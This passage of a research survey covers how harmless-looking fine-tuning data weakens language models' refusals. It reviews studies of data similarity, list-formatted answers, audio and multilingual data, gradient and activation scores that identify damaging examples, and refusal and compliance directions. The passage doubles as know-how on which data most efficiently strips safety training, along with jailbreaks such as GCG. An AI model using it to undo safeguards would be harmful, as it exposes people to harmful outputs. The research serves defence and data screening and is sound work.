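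Part of the gap existed before the models were trained on the customer's data. Averaged over the datasets used for the selection, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of requests after training on the 5,000 most similar examples, and to 10.3% after training on the 5,000 least similar. Both Gemma models also started with gaps, of about 5 and 9 points. Only the smaller Llama model started with almost no gap (7.0% and 6.7%), and its gaps after training on the customer's data were 5.0 and 3.3 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, so those gaps would be 15 and 10 answers.

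The full safety set, shown in the last column, includes all the similar and supposedly weak examples, yet it protected the model better than the 5,000 least similar examples did in seven of the eight rows. Leaving out the similar examples would therefore usually have been a mistake, because the amount of safety training mattered more than its similarity to the customer's data. Hsiung and colleagues varied only the safety data, so their result doesn't directly show how a model with fixed safety training responds to customer data that is closer to or further from what it already knows.

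### Tight clusters of similar examples

In the same paper, Hsiung and colleagues found that harmless examples that closely resemble each other can do more damage than ones chosen for their resemblance to harmful examples. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by representation and took 100 random examples from a cluster of requests for lists, such as three tips for staying healthy. Fine-tuning Llama 2's chat version on these did 15.7% more damage than fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples closest to openly harmful ones, a selection method from earlier work. A cluster from Dolly, with tasks such as sorting musicians into DJs and singers, did 16.3% more damage than the corresponding Dolly selection.

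The list examples also damaged safety far more than Alpaca as a whole. The team's own Llama 2 7B model, trained on all the safety examples, initially gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time. This rate rose to 32.3% after about 2,400 steps on 52,000 Alpaca examples, but to 69.7% after 25 steps on the 100 list examples at half the learning rate. The same number of steps on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 64.0%.

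Hsiung and colleagues think the model overfits to such uniform data. The list format itself may instead weaken safety, because the team picked a cluster of lists after noticing that the examples nearest to harmful text were mostly lists. Comparing the list cluster with equally tight clusters of other kinds, such as short definitions or translations, would distinguish the two explanations.

### Closeness to harmful text

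Harmless data can also resemble harmful requests. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied this in models that take speech as input. Speech is useful here because a recording can resemble a harmful request in its words or its sound.

The team measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from each harmless recording to the nearest spoken harmful request. They compared meanings by transcribing the recordings and using a text encoder, and compared sounds using an encoder that responds to features such as voice and intonation. They fine-tuned three models on the closest quarter, half or three quarters of a set of spoken questions with harmless answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful spoken AdvBench requests that the models complied with after training on a quarter of the data.

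| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Farthest in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 3.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 5.2 |

Kimi-Audio's compliance with harmful requests depended heavily on which quarter of the data it was fine-tuned on. The quarter closest in meaning raised compliance on AdvBench to 87.1%, while a random quarter hardly changed it. The 87.1% figure is unusually high. On SafetyBench, a second set of harmful requests, the same model's rate rose only from 14.2% to 26.3%, and neither of the other models exceeded 38% on AdvBench in experiments with this dataset.

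Which kind of similarity to harmful requests weakens safety most also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-Omni, similarity of sound weakened safety more than similarity of meaning, but Audio Flamingo 3 became safer after training on the harmless recordings that sounded most like harmful requests. Roh and colleagues attribute this difference to how each model converts audio before passing it to its language model. One speech synthesiser produced all the harmful requests, so similarity of sound may partly mean similarity to that synthetic voice.

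Training on data far from harmful text sometimes weakened safety too. Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 became safer after training on the quarter of the data farthest in meaning, but Qwen2.5-Omni's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The 5.2% figure needs checking because it and the corresponding SafetyBench figure exactly match those for the random quarter, which may be a copying error. Training on the recordings farthest in sound raised Qwen2.5-Omni's compliance to 10.8%.

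The content of the examples may by itself determine little of their effect on safety. To compare text with audio, the team fine-tuned two of the models on transcripts of the recordings closest in meaning. Audio Flamingo 3's compliance with AdvBench fell to 2.1%, although the same examples as audio had raised it to 20.2%. Qwen2.5-Omni's compliance was higher after training on the transcripts (16.4%) than on the audio (9.4%). A filter based only on the words would have given both versions the same risk score.

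### Telecom standards

Fine-tuning on real specialist data is a less controlled test. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on questions about telecommunications, drawn from technical standards and engineering practice. They used datasets of 80, about 8,000 and about 600,000 examples, keeping a fifth of each for testing. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe when the models were given DirectHarm, a general set of harmful requests.

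| Model | Before | 80 examples | 8,000 examples | 600,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 34.5 |

All nine runs raised the flagged rate. With a batch size of 32, five epochs on the smallest dataset took about 10 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the middle one and 30,000 for two epochs on the largest. Yet the two smaller datasets did almost the same damage. The learning rate was fairly high, at 0.0001, and the datasets differ in content as well as size.

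The study doesn't establish whether the subject's unfamiliarity caused the loss of safety, because it did not measure how far the subject was from what the models already knew. It also has no comparison with the same number of examples on an everyday subject, so ordinary instructions might have done the same damage with the same settings. Each model's accuracy before fine-tuning is a rough measure of its familiarity with the material, and it doesn't consistently predict the losses. Qwen had the lowest accuracy on the smallest dataset and the highest on the middle one, yet it lost slightly more safety than the other models in both cases.

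Djuhera and colleagues also tested two published telecom models, and about 78% of each model's responses on DirectHarm were flagged. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning eroded safety training, because these models may never have learned to refuse. Their developers continued pre-training base models on telecom documents, then taught them to follow instructions without any safety examples.

### The same data in nine languages

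Translating fine-tuning data can change how familiar it is to the model while keeping its meaning nearly constant. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* translated 1,000 harmless English questions and answers into eight languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Tagalog and Irish. The researchers fine-tuned six models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each version, using three random seeds. They then ran SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of the training data.

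The effects varied widely by model and training language. Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the harmful English requests before fine-tuning, 65.5% after training on the English data and 76.8% after training on the Hindi version. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Most of the Qwen3-0.6B versions complied with fewer harmful requests, but they also answered fewer harmless ones, so they had probably become less capable overall.

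The researchers found no sign that training in less familiar languages does more damage, using the amount of text online as a measure of familiarity. In two of the six models, compliance with harmful requests in the training language rose more for languages with more text online, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. The other four models showed no significant relationship, and no model showed one when tested in English. Online text is only a rough measure of what a model has seen, and Irish, the language with the least of it, also had the worst data. Reviewers judged 17% of the sampled Irish translations inaccurate.

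The amount of internal change was no better at predicting how much a model's behaviour would change. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning shifted the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, training in English caused the largest shift, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original compliance rate. Training in other languages caused smaller shifts but changed behaviour more, towards compliance in both Llama models and towards refusal in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

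A model can also become less safe in a language that is absent from the fine-tuning data. When Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated their experiment with only English and Chinese examples, the share of Korean answers that were flagged still rose to about 18%, much as it had when the data included Korean.

### Whether both claims can be true

Fraser and colleagues' experiment suggests that unfamiliar data erodes safety, while Hsiung and colleagues' experiment suggests that data close to the safety examples erodes it. These findings contradict each other as general rules about distance, but the two teams varied different things. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the answers, while Hsiung and colleagues kept the customer's data the same and changed the safety examples.

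The mathematics of a single layer shows how both could hold. When a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the gradient from one token is the product of x and an error signal δ, which describes how the layer's output should change to make the wanted token more probable. The dot product that determines the side effect of a training step on the safety loss then splits into two factors:

$$g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}} = (\delta_{\text{user}}\cdot\delta_{\text{safe}})\,(x_{\text{user}}\cdot x_{\text{safe}})$$

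The second factor is large when the customer's example and the safety example have similar representations. The first factor depends on the answers. If the model already gives the customer's answer with near certainty, δ_user is close to zero and the safety loss barely changes, however similar the examples are. If the answer is unfamiliar, δ_user is larger. If that answer also pushes the output away from a refusal, the first factor is negative and the safety loss rises. On this account, most damage comes from data whose requests resemble those in the safety examples but whose answers the model would not have given.

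This description fits the harmless requests that Wang, Hu and colleagues chose because the model used to refuse them. It also fits closeness to harmful text, since safety examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and data that resembles the requests will often resemble the examples. But the formula covers only one layer, one pair of tokens and one small step. Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity at the end of the answer, while a refusal usually begins in the answer's first few words. The formula also doesn't explain why 100 tips and lists, which seem unrelated to any refusal, did so much damage.

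An experiment could test the account by varying both kinds of distance at once. It would need a model with published safety examples, such as Olmo 3. Researchers would collect harmless requests that lie near those examples and others that lie far from them, then pair each request with either the model's own answer or an equally correct one from another source. The answers would need to match in length and format, and every run would use the same number of steps. The possible explanations predict different results:

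| Requests | Answers | If unfamiliar answers do the damage | If closeness does | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from safety examples | Model's own | Little loss | Little loss | Little loss |
| Far from safety examples | Another source | Large loss | Little loss | Little loss |
| Near safety examples | Model's own | Little loss | Large loss | Little loss |
| Near safety examples | Another source | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss |

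An experiment could separate the effect of closeness to safety examples from that of closeness to harmful text. Researchers could train a model to refuse requests about some dangers, such as weapons and fraud, and leave others, such as drugs, out of the safety training. Harmless pharmacy questions would then be close to harmful text but further from any safety example. If fine-tuning on them weakened the model's refusals about weapons as much as fine-tuning on harmless firearms questions did, closeness to the safety examples could not be the main cause.

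## Finding the examples responsible by gradient similarity

If a minority of harmless-looking examples causes most of the damage to a model's refusals, a provider would want to find them before training. Reading the examples is little help, because a reader can't tell from a list of money-saving tips how training on it will affect refusals. Researchers have instead compared each example's gradient with the gradients of openly harmful answers.

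### From one update step to a score

The comparison relies on the same calculus that gives the side effect of a training step on the safety loss. Let z be a customer's example and z′ a harmful request with a harmful answer. If the weights move slightly from θ to θ′, the loss on z′ becomes approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

A plain update step on z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z; θ). Substituting that for θ′ − θ gives

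$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

The left side is the decrease in loss on the harmful answer, so a positive inner product means that training on z makes the harmful answer more likely.

Suppose a model has only two weights, both 0, and its loss on the harmful answer is ½[(θ₁ + 2)² + (θ₂ + 1)²]. This loss starts at 2.5, with gradient (2, 1). If the customer's example has gradient (1, 2), the inner product is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that one step on the customer's example will lower the harmful answer's loss by 0.4. The step moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2), and the loss actually falls by 0.375, to 2.125.

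### Subtracting the similarity to refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this approximation to rank the harmless examples in Alpaca and Dolly. They took ten harmful requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer, and averaged the ten gradients to get g_harm. They then paired the same requests with safe replies, mostly refusals, and averaged those gradients to get g_safe. Each harmless example received the score

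$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

The similarity score used gradients of the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually determine whether the model refuses. The gradients were scaled to equal length, so the score compared only their directions.

The second term matters because a harmful answer and a refusal of the same request both respond to the same words in fluent English, so part of their gradients will coincide. In the two-weight example, let g_harm be (2, 1) and g_safe be (2, −1), which share their first component. The table shows the predicted effect, without the scaling, of one step on each of three harmless examples.

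| Example | Gradient | Fall in harmful-answer loss | Fall in refusal loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| B | (3, −1) | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| C | (−3, 1) | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

Example B strengthens the model's tendency to refuse because it makes refusals more probable by a larger factor than harmful answers. Example C makes both less probable, but it reduces the probability of refusals more, which weakens the tendency to refuse. Ranking the examples only by their similarity to harmful answers would wrongly label B the most dangerous and C the safest.

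Something like this may have happened in He and colleagues' experiments. When they ranked Alpaca examples by similarity to harmful answers alone, fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples led Llama-2-7b-Chat to give fully harmful answers to 46.6% of test requests, compared with 53.1% for the 100 lowest-ranked. The gap was wider for Dolly, at 4.9% for the highest-ranked and 47.9% for the lowest. When they subtracted similarity to refusals from the score, the highest-ranked examples produced more harmful answers in both datasets, with 66.5% against 3.8% for Alpaca and 53.3% against 17.5% for Dolly. The team suggested only that the original score had missed some confounding factor, so the shared component is a plausible but untested explanation.

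Another method, representation matching, needs no gradients and takes less compute. It selects the harmless examples whose final hidden states, taken at the last token of each answer, have the highest cosine similarity to those of the harmful examples.

### A hundred examples against the whole dataset

The team fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat on different datasets, using five random seeds for each. GPT-3.5 rated the answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 5, with the standard deviation across runs. Before fine-tuning, this share was 0%.

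| Training data | Answers rated 5 (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| 100 selected by gradient | 66.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 selected by representation | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6 | 9.2 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 65.8 | 3.0 |

The runs on 100 examples used a batch size of 20 for five epochs, or 25 update steps. One epoch on all of Alpaca takes about 390 steps at a batch size of 128, which Qi and colleagues also used. The whole-dataset run therefore took nearly 16 times as many steps and processed 100 times as many examples, counting repeats, but did about half as much damage as the selected examples.

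The comparison between random and selected examples gives the clearest evidence that composition matters. Both runs used the same number of examples and steps, but the rate was more than 50 points higher with the selected examples. Volume seems to matter too, since all of Alpaca weakened safety more than 100 random examples from it, although the batch size and number of epochs also changed. On Dolly the effect of volume looks larger. The rate was 8.2% for 100 random examples, 44.8% for the whole dataset and 53.3% (with a standard deviation of 17.4 points) for the 100 selected examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* repeated the Alpaca comparison with a different test set and found average harmfulness scores of 1.13 for random examples, 1.38 for the whole dataset and 3.52 for the selected ones.

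These results show that a small set of harmless examples is enough to break this model's refusals, but not that the same 100 examples cause the damage when a customer trains on all of Alpaca. The small run used batches of 20 for five epochs, while the full run used batches of 128 for one epoch, so each example had about 32 times as much weight in the small run. Testing whether those examples are responsible in the full run would require removing them from the dataset and training again.

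### Lists and maths problems

When the team read the selected examples, they found many lists, bullet points and maths problems. The answers in all the top Alpaca examples from representation matching were lists. Of the 100 selected by gradient, 45 were requests for a list. In about half of the top Dolly selection, the answers began as lists.

They then tested these formats directly by fine-tuning on 100 random examples of each. List requests from Alpaca gave a rate of 39.4% and maths questions gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds. In a better-controlled test, they rewrote the answers in random examples as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start, and the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The requests and most of the wording stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the format itself weakens refusals in Llama 2.

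A likely reason is that a model that has learned to begin its answers with "1." is less likely to begin with "I'm sorry", and once it starts a list, it tends to continue it. This would also explain why 100 lists of tips weakened safety training so much in Hsiung and colleagues' experiment.

The maths results need a different explanation, because maths answers don't usually begin with a list number. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems from GSM8K gave a rate of 41.0%. The 100 problems with the highest gradient scores gave 53.4%, and the 100 with the lowest gave 19.4%. Accuracy on new problems was 21.0% and 19.2% respectively, so choosing the safer examples lowered it by only 1.8 percentage points. Representation matching failed on maths, where its top 100 problems gave a rate of 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%, the reverse of what it should have predicted.

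The similarities behind these rankings are very small. The average cosine similarity to the harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. Training on the random examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 13.0%, although their negative similarity, taken alone, would suggest a decrease.

### Scoring a million examples

Computing a gradient for every example takes a lot of processing, and storing the gradients is even harder. A model with 0.6 billion weights has a gradient of 0.6 billion numbers for each example, so the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuning dataset, would need more than 500 trillion numbers. In October 2026, *Follow the Gradient* scored this dataset in an hour and one minute on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

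The method, SimpleLoRIF, saves work in several ways. It computes gradients with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and only for the last four of the model's transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up the network). SimpleLoRIF multiplies each layer's inputs and error signals by fixed random matrices, which shrinks the layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 grid while roughly preserving inner products. It then approximates the grid by the product of two vectors, u and v, and stores only those 64 numbers. The similarity of two examples is

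$$s(z,z') = \sum_{\text{layers}} (u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$$

This is the inner product of the two compressed gradients. SimpleLoRIF omits a correction for curvature that the earlier method LoRIF included, because ranking the examples doesn't require an accurate estimate of each one's effect.

The researchers first tested the method on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. For 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 matching secure ones, they measured how similar each example's gradient was to those of harmful answers that the misaligned models had given to unrelated questions. The AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, where 0.5 is chance.

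However, those gradients came from models that had already been trained on the insecure code. With the original models, the AUC was close to chance for Qwen (0.552) and below chance for Mistral (0.431). The result is useful for investigating a model that is already misaligned, but a provider screening a customer's file has only the original model. The score can also depend on which model's harmful answers are used. When the researchers used the misaligned Qwen model's gradients with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the ranking was mostly backwards.

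### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

The same paper comes closer to testing whether high-scoring examples are responsible for damage in a large dataset. The researchers compared the gradient of every Tulu 3 example with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples with the most similar gradients, about 188,000, and called the rest SafeTulu. They then trained four models on SafeTulu, with three random seeds each, for 2,297 steps at a batch size of 128.

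For comparison, they trained the same models on the full dataset and on versions missing 20% of the examples, chosen at random, by a language model's ratings of each example's content, or by He and colleagues' two-sided score. The table shows how often GCG, an automated jailbreak that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request, succeeded against each model.

| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Content judge | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
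|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. It also gave the lowest rate against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful request over several turns, but the improvements were only 3 to 7 points. Removing examples at random didn't help the three smaller models, so training on fewer distinct examples can't explain their gains with SafeTulu.

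The model's ability changed little. The next table gives scores after training on the full dataset, then after training on SafeTulu. The last column is the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refused.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Coding (MBPP) | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 52.6, 58.1 | 19.8, 22.4 | 37.8, 40.2 | 65.3, 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4, 32.6 | 15.3, 15.8 | 24.9, 25.6 | 70.9, 67.1 |
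| Olmo 2 1B | 35.2, 36.7 | 14.4, 13.6 | 12.7, 12.7 | 49.5, 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5, 67.5 | 29.3, 31.6 | 55.3, 55.2 | 68.6, 66.5 |

Wrong refusals barely changed, so the models did not become safer simply by refusing more of everything. The filter probably didn't cause Qwen's apparent gains in ability, because Qwen's scores after training on the full dataset varied a lot between seeds, and removing examples at random also raised its instruction-following score from 37.2 to 45.2.

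The evidence that a minority of examples causes the harm is incomplete. Most of the successful attacks on the smaller models still worked after filtering. The paper gives no attack success rates from before training, so it compares datasets without measuring how much safety any model lost. Both safety tests used jailbreaks rather than plain harmful requests. Removing more data also eventually stopped helping. For the small Llama model, the GCG success rate fell from 38.0% to 35.0% with 5% removed, 33.7% with 10% and 30.3% with 20%, but rose to 39.0% with 40%.

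### What the filter removed

The gradient filter removed very different shares of datasets that look alike. Tulu 3 contains three large sets of maths problems. The content judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of the first, 17.2% of the second and 19.4% of the third. In the first set, examples in which Python code had crashed were 1.71 times as common among the examples the gradient filter removed as among those it kept. Elsewhere it tended to remove simple requests for a Python function and arithmetic word problems, and to keep problems that needed algebra or calculus.

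The researchers suggested that direct answers may teach the model a general habit of complying, but they stressed that these findings are only correlations. Nobody has, for example, removed only the crashed code and measured the effect.

The filter also removed many examples that should protect a model, including 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that include refusals of harmful requests. One removed example is a one-sentence refusal of a request about illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF measures only similarity to unsafe answers and doesn't subtract similarity to refusals, so it can produce the error shown in example B.

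Safety surprisingly improved even though refusals were among the examples removed. The other removed examples may have done enough damage to outweigh the lost refusals, or the short refusals may have been less useful than the more detailed ones that remained. The loss of refusals might also explain why removing 40% was worse than removing 20%. Training on SafeTulu with the deleted refusals restored would help settle this.

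He and colleagues' score subtracts similarity to refusals, but filtering with it helped little. The comparison may have put their method at a disadvantage. They had used ten harmful requests from a single category because they suspected that averaging over many kinds of harm adds noise, whereas the version in the comparison averaged over SafeRLHF's broad range. SimpleLoRIF sorts the unsafe answers into clusters, so it doesn't rely on a single average.

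### How far a first step can predict

All these scores use gradients from the model before training. In the two-weight example, the prediction was accurate for one step. If training continues and the customer's example keeps the same gradient, the formula predicts that the harmful answer's loss will have fallen by 4 after ten steps, but it has fallen by only 1.5. After 20 steps, the predicted fall is 8, but the loss is 2 higher than before training, because the weights have moved past the point where the harmful answer was most probable.

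Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, proved a bound on this kind of error. They considered the change in a safety measure S if someone leaves out one example and repeats the training. For n steps at a small, constant learning rate η, they showed that

$$\text{effect of removing } z = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[g(z)\cdot\nabla S\big] + O(n\eta^2)$$

where the average runs over the weights that the model passes through during training. Compared with the main term, the error grows in proportion to nη, the same rough measure of dose as Λ. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the longest and most aggressive runs, which may also be the ones that do the most damage. In practice, Hu and colleagues use only the starting weights, which adds a further error that the theorem doesn't cover. It also concerns the removal of one example, while a filter removes hundreds or thousands whose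 effects may interact.

Experiments suggest that the starting gradients can remain useful for longer than this might imply. One reason is that much of the damage can happen early. In a test with one run per setting, He and colleagues' selected examples gave a rate of 48.8% after one epoch (five steps) and 54.8% after 25 steps.

Hu and colleagues tested their score on a much longer run. They mixed 100 of the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs, or about 690 steps. Their score compares each example's gradient with the direction that makes the model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot") than with "Sure". They needed only one such request to compute the score, and scoring the whole dataset took about as long as one epoch of training.

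Without a filter, the trained model complied with 75% of harmful requests. Filtering by gradient cut this to 1%, compared with 53% when filtering with Llama Guard and 29% with OpenAI's moderation tool. Usefulness for summarising did not change. Gradients can therefore reveal damaging examples that content filters miss. However, those 100 examples were written to weaken the model, so they differed sharply from the summaries, and a customer's ordinary file may have no such separate group.

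### Length and the choice of harmful examples

A gradient score can also respond to features that have little to do with safety. He and colleagues found that unscaled gradients favoured short answers. The gradients of different tokens partly cancel out, so a long answer often has a smaller average gradient than a short one. Scaling every gradient to the same magnitude removes that advantage, although the gradients of short answers may still point in distinctive directions. *Follow the Gradient* checked for this bias in the 11 main parts of Tulu 3. The removed examples were at least 20% shorter than the others in six parts, about the same length in four and 11% longer in one, so length explains at most part of the selection.

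The ranking also depends on the harmful examples used for comparison. With ten requests about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 Alpaca examples gave a rate of 40.2% instead of 66.5%, and 32 of the 100 were now maths or unit-conversion questions. Using five harmful requests instead of ten cut the rate from 54.8% to 17.1% in a single run. If a provider used this method to filter customer data, the data it flagged as risky would depend partly on the handful of harmful examples it chose.

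*DataShield* describes gradient features as noisy and computationally intensive, and instead scores examples by their movement along a "compliance" direction in the model's activations. These scores don't require gradients, but they still require a reference set of harmful requests.

### The old selection on newer models

The 100 Alpaca examples from He and colleagues did much less damage in a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned three newer models on them with LoRA and measured the average harmfulness score on AdvBench. The table also shows their results for ordinary cleaned Alpaca, openly harmful data and their own set of harmless requests that were initially refused.

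| Model | Ordinary Alpaca | He and colleagues' 100 | Initially refused requests | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 1.20 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.59 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The selected examples still did slightly more damage than ordinary Alpaca data, but far less than in the original experiment, where Llama 2's score rose from 1.0 to 3.8. Too little training is unlikely to explain the difference, since the model saw each of the 100 examples 12 times in each run (300 steps at a batch size of 4).

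Newer models might be more resistant to losing their safety training, or examples chosen with Llama 2's gradients might not suit them. The other columns are evidence against the first explanation, since the same models became much less safe after training on harmless requests that they had initially refused. He and colleagues' own tests are also evidence against it. After full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama 3 8B gave fully harmful answers to 25.9% of requests, about twice Llama 2's rate. Using the 100 examples selected with Llama 2's gradients raised this only to 43.3%. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 34.2% with random examples and 48.8% with selected ones. The selected examples still weakened safety more than random ones on both models, but the difference fell from 53.5 percentage points on Llama 2 to 17.4 on Llama 3 and 14.6 on Gemma.

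Recomputing the scores with each new model would solve the problem of poor transfer, but that is not the only problem. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recomputed the scores for three models, selecting 1,000 Alpaca examples each time. They compared He and colleagues' gradient score with their own method, which uses activations from the layer that most affects refusals. The table shows the percentage of answers to HarmBench requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

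| Model | Before | Random 1,000 | Gradient score | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0 | 11.0 | 24.5 | 31.0 |

The recomputed gradient score worked on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On Llama 3.1, it selected examples that did less damage than random ones, and the same happened on two other sets of harmful requests. Li and colleagues' method did find examples in Alpaca that weakened Llama 3.1, so the gradient score itself seems to be the problem for this model, even when recomputed.

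At least for Llama 3.1, poor selection therefore explains most of the weak results in 2026 better than sturdier models do. The training method may also have contributed, since Wang and colleagues used LoRA while He and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. No experiment has separated the effect of selection from that of the training method. Nobody has published a recomputed selection for Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-4B, so their Alpaca results could still partly reflect better resistance to that kind of data.

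Transfer isn't always poor, since SafeTulu used one small Qwen model's gradients and helped models from three families. But that filter removed a fifth of a very large dataset, which requires much less precision than picking the 100 worst examples. A second method, *DataShield*, combines scores from several models so that one filtered dataset can work for many models. A provider with only one model to protect could use that model's own scores, but given the Llama 3.1 result, it would still have to train on the filtered data and test the model's refusals.

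## Drift inside the model: activations and weights

Gradient scores rank examples before training begins, so they give only indirect evidence about what changes inside the model during training. Other researchers have compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, or tracked its weights during training. They look for drift in particular directions, because a model can change a great deal and still refuse harmful requests.

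### How to extract a refusal direction

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for every token. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the vector typically has about 4,000 entries. Researchers look for a direction in this space that separates refusing from complying, and they usually start with a difference of averages. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) record the activation x at the last token of each prompt and compute, for each layer,

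$$r = \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmless}})$$

They then scale r to length 1. An activation's projection is its dot product with this unit vector, and it measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Suppose activations had only two entries, and harmful requests averaged (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 4). Then r is (4, −3), and the unit vector is (0.8, −0.6). A request at (5, 1) has a projection of 3.4. If fine-tuning moves it to (4, 2), the projection falls to 2.0, closer to the harmless average of −1.6.

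A vector like this might capture something other than refusal, such as the vocabulary of crime. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) therefore sets two tests for a refusal direction. Adding it to the activations should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run both tests on candidate directions from different layers and token positions, and keep the direction with the largest combined effect.

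An aligned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference of averages mixes the harmfulness of the request with the decision to refuse. *DataShield*, from June 2026, separates the two by holding the request fixed. Its researchers took 100 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and averaged the activations h over the tokens of each answer:

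$$v = \text{mean}\,h(\text{request, harmful answer}) - \text{mean}\,h(\text{request, refusal})$$

This vector is the compliance direction. The researchers took a second direction, for harmfulness, from the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the two directions are almost at right angles, so activations can move along one without moving along the other.

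### Harm recognised, but less often refused

*DataShield* compares Llama 3 8B's activations on the DirectHarm requests before and after benign fine-tuning, projecting the activation at the end of each request onto the compliance and harmfulness directions. From the middle layers onwards, the fine-tuned model's activations lay much further along the compliance direction, while the harmfulness projection changed only slightly. Harmful and harmless requests also remained clearly separate in a two-dimensional plot of the activations. The fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but leaned more towards complying. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* describes the same pattern.

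This evidence is correlational. The researchers measured where the activations had moved, but did not move them back to see whether refusals returned. Harmful answers also differ from refusals in length and detail, so part of the shift could reflect a tendency towards fuller answers of any kind.

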